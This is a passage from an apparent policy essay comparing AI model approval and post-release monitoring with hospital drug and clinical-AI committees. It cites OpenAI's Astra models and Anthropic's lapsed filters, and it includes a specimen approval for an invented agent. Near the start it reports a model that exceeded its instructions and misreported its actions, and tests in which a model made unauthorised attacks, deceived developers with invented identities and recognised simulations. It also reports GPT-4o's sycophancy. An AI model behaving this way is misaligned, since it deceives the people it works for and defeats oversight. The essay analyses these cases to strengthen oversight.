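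The last possibility would make this an easy refusal. Businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did, so commercial interest and safety pointed in roughly the same direction. A harder test would be refusing a model that customers love and whose risks fall mostly on other people, such as one unusually good at helping strangers design weapons.

OpenAI also hasn't explained what the "bar" was. Its reason for caution was easier to trace two months earlier, when it slowed work on the original Astra because its Preparedness Framework required the right safeguards before work continued, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). That framework has no capability threshold for deception or ignoring instructions. GPT-6.1 Astra may have failed a written standard that outsiders haven't seen, or someone may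 have judged it not good enough.

Refusing only models that are worse than their predecessors isn't a very reassuring standard, because it depends on how good the predecessors were. On the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, Britain's AI Security Institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale. In simulations, it carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did, for instance by making up identities to deceive software developers. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so real use might look different, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real.

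Outside experts praised the decision and noticed the same gaps. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, called for independent oversight of such decisions and a way to find out how they are made. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science in London, said the published information doesn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. Without the scores, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra missed the standard by a little or a lot.

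OpenAI plans to keep using the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 while it works on the failings. So this refusal resembles those of the WHO committee, which approved most of the documents it had rejected after they were resubmitted. Approval is fine if the problems are gone, but Barez warns that training a model to do better on the tests it failed doesn't necessarily fix the underlying cause. Whoever reviews the next version should therefore include tests that its developers haven't seen.

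OpenAI could answer most of these questions in a page that gave the date of the decision, the standard the model missed and by how much, what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, and who decided. None of this would help an attacker. If the group did stop the release, OpenAI would have the best evidence yet that its committee doesn't just approve whatever it reviews.

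## Monitoring after approval

After a committee approves a proposal, it still has to find out whether its decision was right. Drug committees limit who can get a drug at first, then review the drug again once staff have used it on patients. AI companies can monitor their products much more closely than hospitals can monitor drugs, but they replace those products far more often, which makes it harder to decide when to review them again.

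### Restrictions and reviews in hospitals

Under the guideline by Ciccarello and colleagues, a drug committee that has approved the new blood thinner can set criteria that each patient must meet before the pharmacy dispenses it, such as having tried the older drug without success.

A committee can let any prescriber request a drug but have a specialist service approve each order, as Bellevue did with gentamicin, instead of reserving the drug for certain prescribers. This takes more work, but a specialist considers every patient and soon learns what mistakes colleagues make.

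A medication-use evaluation shows whether the restrictions are working. Suppose a pharmacist checks 100 patients who received the blood thinner and finds that 30 didn't meet the criteria. The committee might remind prescribers of the rule or have the ordering system enforce it. It might also find that the 30 did well and that its criteria were too strict. Ciccarello and colleagues consider the evaluation at 6 to 12 months especially important for drugs that staff might use inappropriately or that could cause harm. A hospital can also use an evaluation to measure the effect of a new restriction.

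The committee can't wait that long to respond to serious injuries. The guideline therefore recommends that it consistently review the hospital's own medication errors, including near misses, and learn from events at other hospitals. If important new data appear, a pharmacist writes an addendum to the original monograph, and members can compare the new data with what they believed when they approved the drug. They can also set a reassessment date when they approve a drug. This is a good habit because nobody then has to argue that the drug deserves suspicion to have it reviewed.

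The periodic reviews of whole drug classes also cover drugs that aren't on the formulary, and may use the hospital's own results. After a review, the committee may change a drug's restrictions without removing the drug from the formulary.

### Whether committees follow up in practice

Evidence about what committees actually do is much thinner. For *Formulary Management Activities and Practice Implications*, Matlala, Gous and colleagues (2020) observed 26 meetings of 13 drug committees in Gauteng, a South African province, between February 2013 and February 2014. More than half of the committees reviewed their drug lists. The researchers saw only about two meetings of each committee, so the others may have reviewed theirs at other times.

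Matlala and colleagues grouped the reasons for removing drugs into five categories: doctors were prescribing the drug less, the national list of essential medicines had changed, the drug was in short supply, it didn't suit the level of care, or it cost too much. Disappointing results from a planned evaluation were not among them. These committees were mostly keeping their lists up to date, which is useful but doesn't test whether earlier approvals were right. The researchers recommended a more structured approach.

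Safety did lead to some removals. A district committee discussed injectable phenytoin, a drug that stops seizures, and a member argued that it wasn't safe in primary care clinics because patients need monitoring while they receive it. Clinic staff could control a seizure with another drug and then send the patient to a hospital. Patients who could swallow could take their medicine by mouth, which was much safer. Hospitals could keep giving the injection because they were able to monitor patients.

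This was a sensible way to withdraw a drug, because the committee considered what patients would receive instead and phenytoin remained available where staff could use it safely. An AI company could similarly withdraw a model from the public but leave it with customers who can supervise it. But the argument for withdrawal relied on facts about the drug and the clinics that the committee could have considered years earlier. This case is therefore weaker evidence for follow-up than the Public Health Service clinic's trial of a muscle relaxant, in which surgeons had a year of their own results before they recommended against the drug.

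Good figures on how often a planned evaluation changes a committee's decision are hard to find. Any committee could produce its own by recording how many follow-ups were due, how many were completed on time, and how many led to a new restriction, a looser restriction or a removal. If 30 reviews in a row change nothing, the approvals may have been excellent, but someone should check whether the reviews could have found a problem.

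### The tools an AI company has

AI companies have a rough equivalent of each hospital control.

| Control on a drug | Nearest tool for a model | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria that patients must meet | Permitted uses, with filters that block other requests | People disguise what they want |
| Restriction to specialists or wards | Staged access, starting with vetted customers | Customers share or resell their access |
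| A trial on selected patients | Limits on the number of users or tasks | Problems that appear only at scale stay hidden |
| Medication-use evaluation | Repeat tests and checks of real use | The tests fall behind what the model can do |
| Adverse-event review | Automated monitoring and incident reports | Monitors miss what nobody designed them to find |
| Removal from the formulary | Rollback to an earlier version, or withdrawal | Customers have built products that depend on the model |

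An AI company can check millions of conversations as they happen, whereas a hospital pharmacist may spend weeks going through patients' records. Google (2026) says it monitors continuously after launch, using both automated systems and human review. Its staff examine usage logs, ask users for feedback and follow reports on social media. OpenAI monitors its models across most internal and external uses, including all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

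Withdrawal can also be much faster, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can change it for everyone at once. The company loses this ability if it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), because anyone can keep a copy.

The difficult part of monitoring an AI model is recognising a bad result. Doctors can tell whether a patient on a blood thinner has had a stroke, but someone who takes bad advice from a chatbot may never report it, or even realise that it was bad. Monitoring therefore works best for harms that staff can define in advance, such as an agent deleting files without permission.

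Staff also have to report what they find. OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents on 16 September 2026 and introduced a new process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Reports usually rise when reporting becomes easier, so more reports next year wouldn't necessarily mean that the models had become worse.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes how the company handles incidents. OpenAI may learn of a possible incident from automated monitoring, an employee, a user's complaint, a regulator or the press. Staff judge how severe it is, look for the cause and try to fix it. They may hold a retrospective "if needed".

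OpenAI doesn't state whether the Safety Advisory Group receives these reports. The group should receive them, including those on near misses, because it can't improve its judgement if it never learns which of its recommendations turned out badly. A monthly summary would be enough for minor incidents.

### Eleven months without filters

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against helping anyone build a biological weapon had not been running on the platforms where contractors talk to models and rate their answers (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). The gap lasted almost a year, from May 2025, when the company first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026.

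About 50,000 people had this access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside firms had vetted these people, but Anthropic admits that many of those firms couldn't have screened out a would-be attacker. The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging, so there were none of the usual alerts for reviewers to notice.

Anthropic later had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything people had sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the model's defences, which left 62. This is fairly reassuring, although a model can miss harmful requests, and one serious request would matter more than hundreds of harmless ones.

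Anthropic could look back only because the raw transcripts still existed. Deleting conversations quickly protects users' privacy but makes this kind of search impossible, so before a committee approves a model, it needs to decide how long to keep records. In April 2026, Anthropic said it had finished an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards.

A company can carefully review a safeguard's design on schedule and still fail to notice that the safeguard is off. When Anthropic published its assessment of its models' risks in February, the filters had been off for about nine months, and they stayed off for roughly two more.

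Staff could easily test the filter each day on every route to the model by sending a harmless request that should trigger it and checking that the system blocks and records the request. A hospital could do the same by having a pharmacist confirm that the ordering system stops an unauthorised prescriber.

### OpenAI's six-monthly decision

OpenAI's promises about repeat review are more detailed than most. For example, it promises that its written justification for accepting a risk will name the conditions that could undermine that justification. For a model that is good at hacking, one such condition might be that a customer finds a reliable way past all the safeguards. Naming these conditions is useful only if someone watches for them, and OpenAI doesn't name anyone responsible for doing so.

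For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI may also have to reassess the risks and update the model's safety report after a serious incident, further training or a new integration. But OpenAI decides whether an event has "materially undermined" its reasons for accepting the risk.

When OpenAI makes its six-monthly decision on whether to update the reports on its most capable models, it won't consider an update necessary in three situations:

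- the model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last update
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month
- OpenAI considers the model "similarly safe or safer" under the EU's code of practice.

The first exemption would make little sense in a hospital. Medication-use evaluations are worthwhile even though a tablet never changes, because doctors start giving it to different patients. People also find new uses for an unchanged model, and attackers share methods that work. The third exemption presumably depends on a comparison with an already assessed model, so any mistake in that assessment could carry over.

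The second exemption could apply surprisingly often. A month is about 4.3 weeks. If a company releases a more capable model every *L* weeks, and the six-monthly decision falls at a random point between releases, the chance that the exemption applies is:

Chance = 4.3 ÷ *L*, up to a maximum of 100%

With a release every 26 weeks, the chance that the exemption applies is about 17%. With one every eight weeks it is 54%, and with one every four weeks the exemption always applies. The true chance could be higher, because OpenAI can make the decision early and choose a convenient date.

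This exemption is defensible because experts who spend three weeks reassessing an old model have less time for the new one, which is probably more dangerous. But customers may keep using the old model for months after its successor appears, and a planned successor may be cancelled. If a decision about an older model had come due in September 2026, OpenAI might have skipped the update because it planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it then cancelled.

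OpenAI could fix this by limiting the exemption to models it is about to withdraw and cancelling it if the new model is late. As written, the exemptions seem to affect only the six-monthly decision, so a serious incident should still lead to a reassessment.

OpenAI can also choose to run "lighter-touch" evaluations when it releases an updated model or suspects that the risks have changed. Drug committees similarly use a shortened monograph for a drug that closely resembles one already on the list, but Ciccarello and colleagues allow this only if the committee or its experts agree that the two drugs are equivalent. OpenAI doesn't state who decides that a lighter evaluation is enough.

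### Anthropic's and Google's commitments

As written, Anthropic's commitment is stronger, because its regular Risk Reports cover every released model, even one the company is about to replace. The August 2026 report also covered Model 2, an internal model Anthropic has no plans to release.

A repeat review can change a verdict. In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic divides this part of its argument into eight claims, such as that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A reviewer can check whether each claim still holds in the next report, which is much easier than reconsidering a general impression of safety.

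Anthropic's reports can still be slow to reflect events. The report published on 14 August covered the period only to 15 July. If the next one comes out six months later, an incident on 16 July might not appear in a Risk Report until February 2027. The separate analyses of new models don't help if the problem arises in an old model.

Google's commitments are harder to check. In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) promised to "continue to review and update the safeguards and safety case after deployment", but set no date for doing so. The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) came out in April. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes several of the changes but calls the new governance section "thin" and objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement.

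Google may well review its models more often than either competitor, given how much it says it monitors. But outsiders can easily see when one of Anthropic's scheduled reports is late, while they can't tell when Google has missed a review, because continuous review has no due dates.

### Dates or triggers

An interval of 6 to 12 months gives a hospital time to treat enough patients for a review. An AI company may collect as much experience in a day, so scheduling the first review by the number of uses makes more sense.

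Suppose a committee wants to know whether a certain failure happens as often as once in 100,000 tasks. If failures are independent and the monitor catches all of them, staff need to monitor about 300,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure at that rate. A model that does 200,000 tasks a week reaches that total in about ten days, while one that does 5,000 a week takes more than a year. The committee could review the first model early, but the second would need more testing or tighter limits in the meantime.

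Events can trigger later reviews. A committee might look again when use doubles, when a new kind of customer gets access, after a serious incident, or when further training or a new tool makes the model more capable. OpenAI responded to events in this way in August 2026, when a six-monthly timetable would have been much too slow. OpenAI said it was strengthening its safeguards because of the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold.

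Triggers only work if somebody notices the event. The missing filters at Anthropic triggered nothing because the same fault had turned off the logging. A committee therefore also needs to schedule checks of things that have produced no alarms. Three months seems a reasonable interval for a powerful model, though no study has shown that it is the best one.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI approved a sycophantic update to GPT-4o largely because test users liked it, then withdrew it. The timeline OpenAI published shows how long a withdrawal can take.

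| Date in April 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | OpenAI began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 | The release was complete, and staff began watching users' reactions and internal signals |
| Sunday 27 | OpenAI concluded that the model wasn't behaving as expected; late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm |
| Monday 28 | OpenAI began restoring the previous version |
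| Tuesday 29 | The rollback, which took about 24 hours, would have finished |

The signal took about two days to become clear, the first fix came within hours of the decision, and the old version was back about four days after the release was complete. That is extremely fast by hospital standards, but ChatGPT had so many users that many people could have received bad advice in those four days.

OpenAI sensibly changed the model's standing instructions before rolling the model back. The change was quick but only partly effective, and it gave staff time to carry out the full rollback. Replacing a product that millions of people are using is more delicate than stopping a research model, and staff were worried about causing new faults.

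A rollback also works before anyone understands the problem. OpenAI thought that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone might have combined to make the model sycophantic. Finding out which were responsible could have taken weeks, but OpenAI could restore the old version immediately because it had kept a working copy, as every company should.

Noticing the problem took the longest. OpenAI had made this harder by not proactively announcing the update, which it expected to be subtle, so users may not have realised they were talking to a new version. OpenAI's account also doesn't mention a threshold set in advance for raising an alarm. Staff compared the model with their expectations, which may take longer than checking a threshold because people first have to agree on what they expected.

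An alarm would have had to measure flattery directly, because users had liked the new version in the test. A slower release would also have helped. OpenAI expanded the release to all users in about a day, but it could have held it at 5% of users over the weekend.

Rollback is less useful for agents than for chatbots, because restoring an old version stops further bad advice but can't bring back deleted files or recall an email. A company should therefore limit what an agent can do at first and set lower alarm thresholds than it would for a chatbot.

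### A specimen approval

This approval is for an invented model, Larch 2, an agent that finds and repairs faults in business software. It would replace Larch 1, which can suggest repairs but can't make them.

| Term | Condition |
|---|---|
| Permitted users | 40 business customers whose identity staff have checked; no resale of access |
| Permitted use | Repairs to the customer's own software, with a person approving each change before it goes live |
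| Usage limit | 200,000 tasks a week across all customers |
| Safeguards | Filters against cyberattacks on every route to the model, with a daily test that each one blocks and records a harmless trial request |
| Measures | Unauthorised actions that the monitor detects each week; how many of 50 staged unauthorised actions it catches; customers' complaints |
| First alarm level | Ten unauthorised actions in a week, or fewer than 45 of the 50 staged ones caught: no new customers, and the committee meets within two working days |
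| Second alarm level | One action that damages a system outside the customer's control: suspend Larch 2 immediately |
| Responsible person | The head of deployment monitoring, who doesn't report to the product team and can suspend the model alone; a deputy covers nights and weekends |
| First review | After 300,000 tasks or 30 days, whichever comes first |
| Earlier reassessment | Further training, a new tool or a new type of customer |
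| Expiry | 90 days after approval, unless the committee renews it |

The first alarm level comes from a forecast. Staff told the committee to expect two unauthorised actions per 100,000 tasks, or four a week at the usage limit. If these actions are independent and average *m* a week, the chance of exactly *k* in one week is:

P(*k*) = *m*ᵏ × e⁻ᵐ ÷ *k*!

With an average of four, the chance of ten or more in a week is less than 1%, so false alarms should be rare. If the true average triples to 12, the alarm has about a 76% chance of going off in the first week and a 94% chance within two. Lowering the level to seven would catch the increase in 95% of weeks, but would cause a false alarm about every nine weeks. The committee might accept the extra false alarms for a model that could do more damage.

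The alarm level depends on the usage limit. If customers gave Larch 2 twice as many tasks and it behaved exactly as before, the average would rise to eight, the alarm would go off in about 28% of weeks, and staff would soon start ignoring it. Anyone who wants to raise the limit therefore has to ask the committee to recalculate the alarm level too.

The 50 staged actions test the monitor itself, because a low weekly count could mean either that Larch 2 is behaving well or that the monitor has stopped working.

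Larch 2's permission expires after 90 days unless someone shows the committee why it should continue. Under OpenAI's six-monthly decision, by contrast, a model normally stays in use unless someone finds a reason to act. The expiry date gives the product team a good reason to complete the review on time, because the team will otherwise lose the model. The committee can also use the renewal to loosen a condition that has proved unnecessary, for example by allowing small repairs without a person's approval.

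Customers would go back to Larch 1 on day 91, because they would suffer if they lost Larch 2 and had no replacement. If the company releases Larch 3 after six weeks, that model needs its own approval, and staff still monitor Larch 2 until its last customer has left. Larch 1 has to keep working throughout, and staff should practise switching back to it before the first customer gets Larch 2.

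## Hospital committees that approve clinical AI

Larch 2 is invented, but some hospitals have committees that make similar decisions about real AI models, such as whether staff may use one that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. These committees are the closest match to drug committees, because the hospital usually buys the product and loses no sales by rejecting it. They sometimes judge their colleagues' work too. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that about half of the American hospitals that use AI developed some of it themselves. Most of these tools are probably adapted commercial models, however.

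### UW Health's committee

UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's hospital system, at first had a separate working group for each model. The groups knew their subjects well, but nobody had an overview of all the models or held them all to the same standards. UW Health therefore set up a central committee, which Liao, Adelaine and colleagues (2022) describe in *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*.

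The committee covers any model that affects clinical care, including ones that predict how long patients will stay. It doesn't cover purely financial models, such as one that predicts whether a patient will pay, and it leaves research projects to the university's ethics board. It may also skip AI inside an FDA-approved device if the hospital can't modify the model and others have already measured its performance thoroughly. Skipping these models saves a lot of work, but a model that does well elsewhere may still do badly on UW Health's patients.

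Whoever wants a model fills in the first part of a form before the committee discusses it. The committee can then set up a sub-committee with the experts needed to complete the rest, and it can't approve the model until the form is complete. The sub-committee has to test the model on UW Health's own live data. It measures how many cases the model catches, how many of its alarms are false and how often it raises an alarm. It also checks whether the model treats different groups fairly, what it costs and whether acting on it improves patients' health. Wherever possible, a prediction must lead to some action, which is sensible because a warning that nobody acts on only interrupts people.

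The sub-committee keeps meeting after the model goes live, so the people who assessed the model also monitor it. They know what to expect from it, but they may be slow to admit that their assessment was wrong.

By August 2022 this system had overseen ten deployments, two retirements and one rejection across nine applications. The rejected model never reached patients because it performed too poorly. One of the retired models predicted busy days in an emergency department so the hospital could call in another doctor. It worked, but rising patient numbers led the hospital to increase its daily staffing, after which the predictions were no longer useful.

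These numbers are too small to show how strict the committee is. Liao and colleagues work in the system they describe, and they don't report how many models changed before approval. They also count every outcome as a success, including the "successful non-deployment". Even so, the committee probably doesn't approve models without scrutiny. UW Health has replaced some models with better versions, which it could do only because someone was still measuring how the old ones performed.

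Liao and colleagues admit that the committee may not know about AI that is built into a larger product rather than sold as an algorithm. This gap has probably grown. By 2025, according to Richwine and colleagues, 73% of American hospitals used AI to write up notes from recordings of appointments. Of the hospitals that used AI to draft messages to patients, 77% got it only from the company that supplied their electronic records. Such a feature could arrive in a routine software update, without anyone at the hospital asking for it.

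### Michigan and Tampa

Michigan Medicine's *Clinical Intelligence Committee Charter* allows the committee at the University of Michigan's hospital system to endorse a model or defer it. The charter doesn't mention refusal, but deferring a model indefinitely has the same effect. At least six of the nine voting departments must be present for an endorsement, and every voting member present must vote for it, so one unconvinced member can hold up a model that everyone else wants. At UCSF, by contrast, five votes out of 15 are enough to pass a motion about a drug.

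The committee's power comes largely from its influence over how others use their resources. The hospital's IT department seeks the committee's guidance before assigning staff to an AI project, and few models can progress far without the department's help.

One or both of the co-chairs first examine each request. They meet the requester, check that suitable data exists, and find out whether the hospital or one of its suppliers already has something similar. The committee then decides whether to run the model in the background for six months before considering it for clinical use. This background run is the best feature of the process, because the hospital learns how the model performs on its own patients before anyone relies on it. But the charter sets no date for checking the model again once it is in use.

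The James A. Haley Veterans' Hospital in Tampa, Florida, approved a charter for its AI committee in July 2021. The committee has seven subcommittees, including one for ethics, one for 3D printing, and one that judges commercial products by their relevance, usability, risks, regulatory status, technical requirements and finances. *Establishing a Hospital Artificial Intelligence Committee to Improve Patient Care* (2022), published in *Federal Practitioner* about a year after the charter was approved, reports that the hospital was still evaluating a few products for pathology and radiology.

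*Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026) reports that Duke University's health system had reviewed 52 models by the time it published a description of its review process. This suggests good coverage but doesn't show how often the reviewers stopped or changed anything. UW Health's one rejected model is the only refusal in any of these accounts, so we can't yet compare how strict hospital AI committees are.

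### Why hospitals need to test models themselves

The best argument for local testing is the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of hospitals adopted. Epic Systems, the leading American supplier of electronic patient records, released it in 2018 to score each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic developed and tested the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

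*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) checked the model's scores for 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Its main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The researchers found an AUC of 0.63, compared with the range of 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

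The disagreement was partly about what counts as sepsis. One of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which are imprecise and not what matters to patients (IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so the model could score well by "predicting" what the doctor already knew.

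Michigan's result was typical. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies of the model and found an average AUC of 0.65. But AUCs at individual hospitals ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The highest matched what Epic had promised, and the lowest was slightly worse than chance. A hospital could learn how well the model worked there only by testing it on its own patients.

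Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it at four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. Epic's own tests of the new version had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the study largely supported the company's claim.

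The four sites still differed in ways that matter to a committee.

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUC | Alert level that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

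If Michigan had copied Emory's alert level of 37, it would have missed many of the cases that a level of 14 catches. The AUC is also a poor guide to the number of false alarms. MetroHealth had the best AUC, yet four out of five patients flagged there didn't have sepsis, largely because sepsis was so rare. If *p* is the share of patients with sepsis, *s* the share of those patients whom the model flags, and *f* the share of other patients whom it flags:

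Share of flagged patients with sepsis = *ps* ÷ (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

At MetroHealth, *s* was 60% and *f* was about 4%. If sepsis had been as common there as in Oregon, with *s* and *f* unchanged, about half the flagged patients would have had sepsis. A committee can't calculate this share from the supplier's AUC alone.

Wong and colleagues didn't measure whether the new version saved lives. All four sites had tuned it first, so an untuned copy might do worse. Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using the original.

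### How many hospitals do this

The American Hospital Association's 2024 survey asked hospitals that use predictive AI whether they had evaluated their models on data from their own hospital or health system, according to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*.

| Type of test | At least some models | All or most models | Respondent didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
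| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |

These figures are somewhat reassuring, and the share of hospitals that had tested all or most of their models for bias had risen from 44% a year earlier. About two-thirds also had a committee or task force for predictive AI. But only about half of hospitals replied to the survey, and the better-organised ones may have been more likely to reply. A "test" could also mean anything from running the model in the background for six months to checking it in a spreadsheet for an afternoon. A small rural hospital could truthfully answer yes if its parent system had tested the model only in a large city hospital, where the results might be quite different.

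The survey questions about testing covered only predictive models. The share of hospitals using generative AI, which writes text, reached 77% by 2025, more than double the figure a year earlier. Committees can't use AUC to detect that an AI-written discharge summary left out an allergy, so those that have learned to check sepsis scores need new methods for much of the AI their hospitals now use.

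Accreditation is moving in the same direction, so far through voluntary measures. In September 2025 the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance that recommends local validation and monitoring (ASHE, *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance*). The guidance isn't binding (Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*). In June 2026 the Joint Commission added a voluntary certification that covers a hospital's governance, data management, handling of risk and bias, monitoring and training, but not individual AI products (Hooper Lundy, *Joint Commission Launches AI Governance Certification for Health Care*, 2026). Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), in New Jersey, announced in July that it was the first health network to earn the certification.

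Hospitals may treat certification as a formality, as many did with the 1965 rule on drug committees. Inspectors could make the certificate more meaningful by asking each hospital to show them a model it rejected or changed because of its own tests.

### Review boards in other industries

Organisations other than hospitals also have such committees. *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024) reports interviews with 17 people who worked with AI or data science. Eight had a review board at their organisation: four in health care, two in finance, one at a technology company and one in government. Five of the eight boards, the two in finance and three of the four in health care, could decide whether a project went ahead.

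The technology company's board had no such power. This fits the idea that makers give their reviewers less authority than buyers do, but it is only one company. The researchers also recruited some interviewees at a conference on fairness in AI, so the interviewees may have worked at unusually conscientious organisations.

Nearly all the interviewees struggled to say what success would look like for a board, and none could name a number that would qualify. Some boards counted reviews or approvals. One finance board took the lack of public failures as a sign of success, which is a poor measure because a company with no board could avoid them by luck. One health board counted the problems it had caught before deployment. This is a much better measure because each problem caught is a change the board can point to, although a board could inflate the count with trivial faults.

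Thirteen of the 17 interviewees mentioned tension between responsible AI and profit, often because reviews slow things down. At one health organisation, approval could take more than a year if a tool worked with electronic records. One interviewee said people who work on responsible AI are often among the first to lose their jobs, because they look unproductive by the usual measures of code and efficiency.

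Four interviewees worked at organizations where one person could approve algorithms. Interviewees said this made decisions faster but might give that person too much to do. Otherwise, it has much the same strengths and weaknesses as Anthropic's reliance on a single officer.

### A formulary for AI

Some surgeons want hospitals to borrow more from drug committees. In *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper for an American surgical society, Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) propose an "institutional AI formulary". A committee of clinicians, AI experts and patients would review AI systems. A chief health AI officer would vet new models, monitor existing ones and phase out those that perform badly. Surgeons might need a certificate to use a particular tool, much as some drugs are restricted to specialists.

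The most useful part of Hashimoto and colleagues' proposal is that hospitals should check how doctors use AI day to day, much as hospital pharmacists check how doctors prescribe drugs. One of their examples is a surgeon who applies a risk score designed for planned hernia repairs to an emergency trauma patient. A committee could correctly approve that score and still not prevent the mistake, but a colleague on the ward might prevent it.

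The formulary needs more detail, especially on how a tool would be added. A drug committee compares a new drug with those already on its list, and an AI committee should do the same with tools, or the hospital may end up with several sepsis models. The committee should also record any use of a tool that isn't on the list. This would help it find AI hidden inside larger products, which UW Health's committee can miss.

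Hashimoto and colleagues concede that many hospitals probably lack the money and technical staff for this kind of oversight. Hussein and colleagues found that existing frameworks for governing AI mostly suit large academic centres, and proposed five levels for hospitals with different resources. At the first level, a hospital has no AI committee and largely trusts the supplier's claims. At the second, which they consider the ideal minimum for any hospital system already using AI, it has a basic committee and does some testing. Thorough independent testing starts at the third level, which requires a data science team and a central store of data. The levels are a reasonable guide to what a hospital can afford, but nobody has shown that patients do better at hospitals on the higher levels.

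Small hospitals also have too few patients to measure a model's accuracy precisely, so money wouldn't solve the whole problem. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients a year, 30 of them develop sepsis, and the model catches 18 of the 30. Its detection rate in that sample is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 77%. Even an excellent data scientist couldn't narrow that range much without waiting years for more cases.

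Hospitals should probably share the work. About 71% of American hospitals belong to a larger system, which can run one committee for all of them. Independent hospitals could pool their results, much as Friesen and colleagues suggested that hospitals share a drug formulary. They should do this with similar hospitals, because Wong and colleagues found that the new sepsis model did better at sites that included community or safety-net hospitals than at specialist centres. A small hospital can also wait for someone else's results. One that had waited three years before deciding whether to buy the original sepsis model would probably not have bought it.

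### What buyers and makers can each do

A buyer's committee can test a finished product on the people it will affect and see what happens to them. It can also change how the hospital uses the model, including the alert threshold, who receives the alert and what they do next. If the model still isn't good enough, the hospital can keep its old methods or try another supplier.

Buyers are also freer to publish bad news. Michigan's committee charter lists at least four of the researchers behind the 2021 sepsis study. The charter is undated, so they may have joined after the study, but the hospital evidently didn't mind having them. An Epic employee who wanted to publish the same result would have found it much harder to raise with their boss.

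But a hospital can't repair a supplier's model. Michigan's researchers showed that Epic's original sepsis model was weak, but Epic had to build the better one. A maker's committee can find out what went into the training data, order changes before release and compare results from every customer. If customers report their results, the maker could spot a fault that affects one hospital in fifty and that the other 49 would never see.

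A maker can also protect patients at every hospital by withdrawing a bad model, while a hospital that stops using it protects only its own patients. Many hospitals were still using Epic's original model three years after its replacement came out. Epic could end this by withdrawing the old version once those hospitals have had time to tune the new one. An AI company's committee could set a withdrawal date for the old model whenever it approves a successor. It could also ask large customers for their own test results before it approves the next model, which would give it evidence from outside the company.

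## Checks on the committee from outside it

Customers can tell an AI company that its model is faulty, but they can't see whether its review committee ignored a warning about the fault. The committee isn't a good judge of its own work either, because members know only about the dangers they caught and want to believe their meetings are worthwhile. Coast IRB presumably thought its reviews were sound until government investigators revealed that it had approved a fictitious surgical gel.

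Someone outside the committee therefore has to check it. The company's own auditors can do this for the board, independent assessors can work inside the company and publish what they find, and governments can pass laws and enforce them.

### Internal audit

Internal auditors are people inside a company who check whether its controls work and report to its board. The profession dates from the 1930s, as does the hospital drug committee, and is now standard at banks and listed companies. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out the choices an AI company would face in creating such a team.

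The committee decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release. An auditor later checks whether the committee saw the test results it should have seen, whether anyone overruled it, and whether the company kept to the committee's conditions. Auditors shouldn't approve models themselves, because they would then be checking their own decisions.

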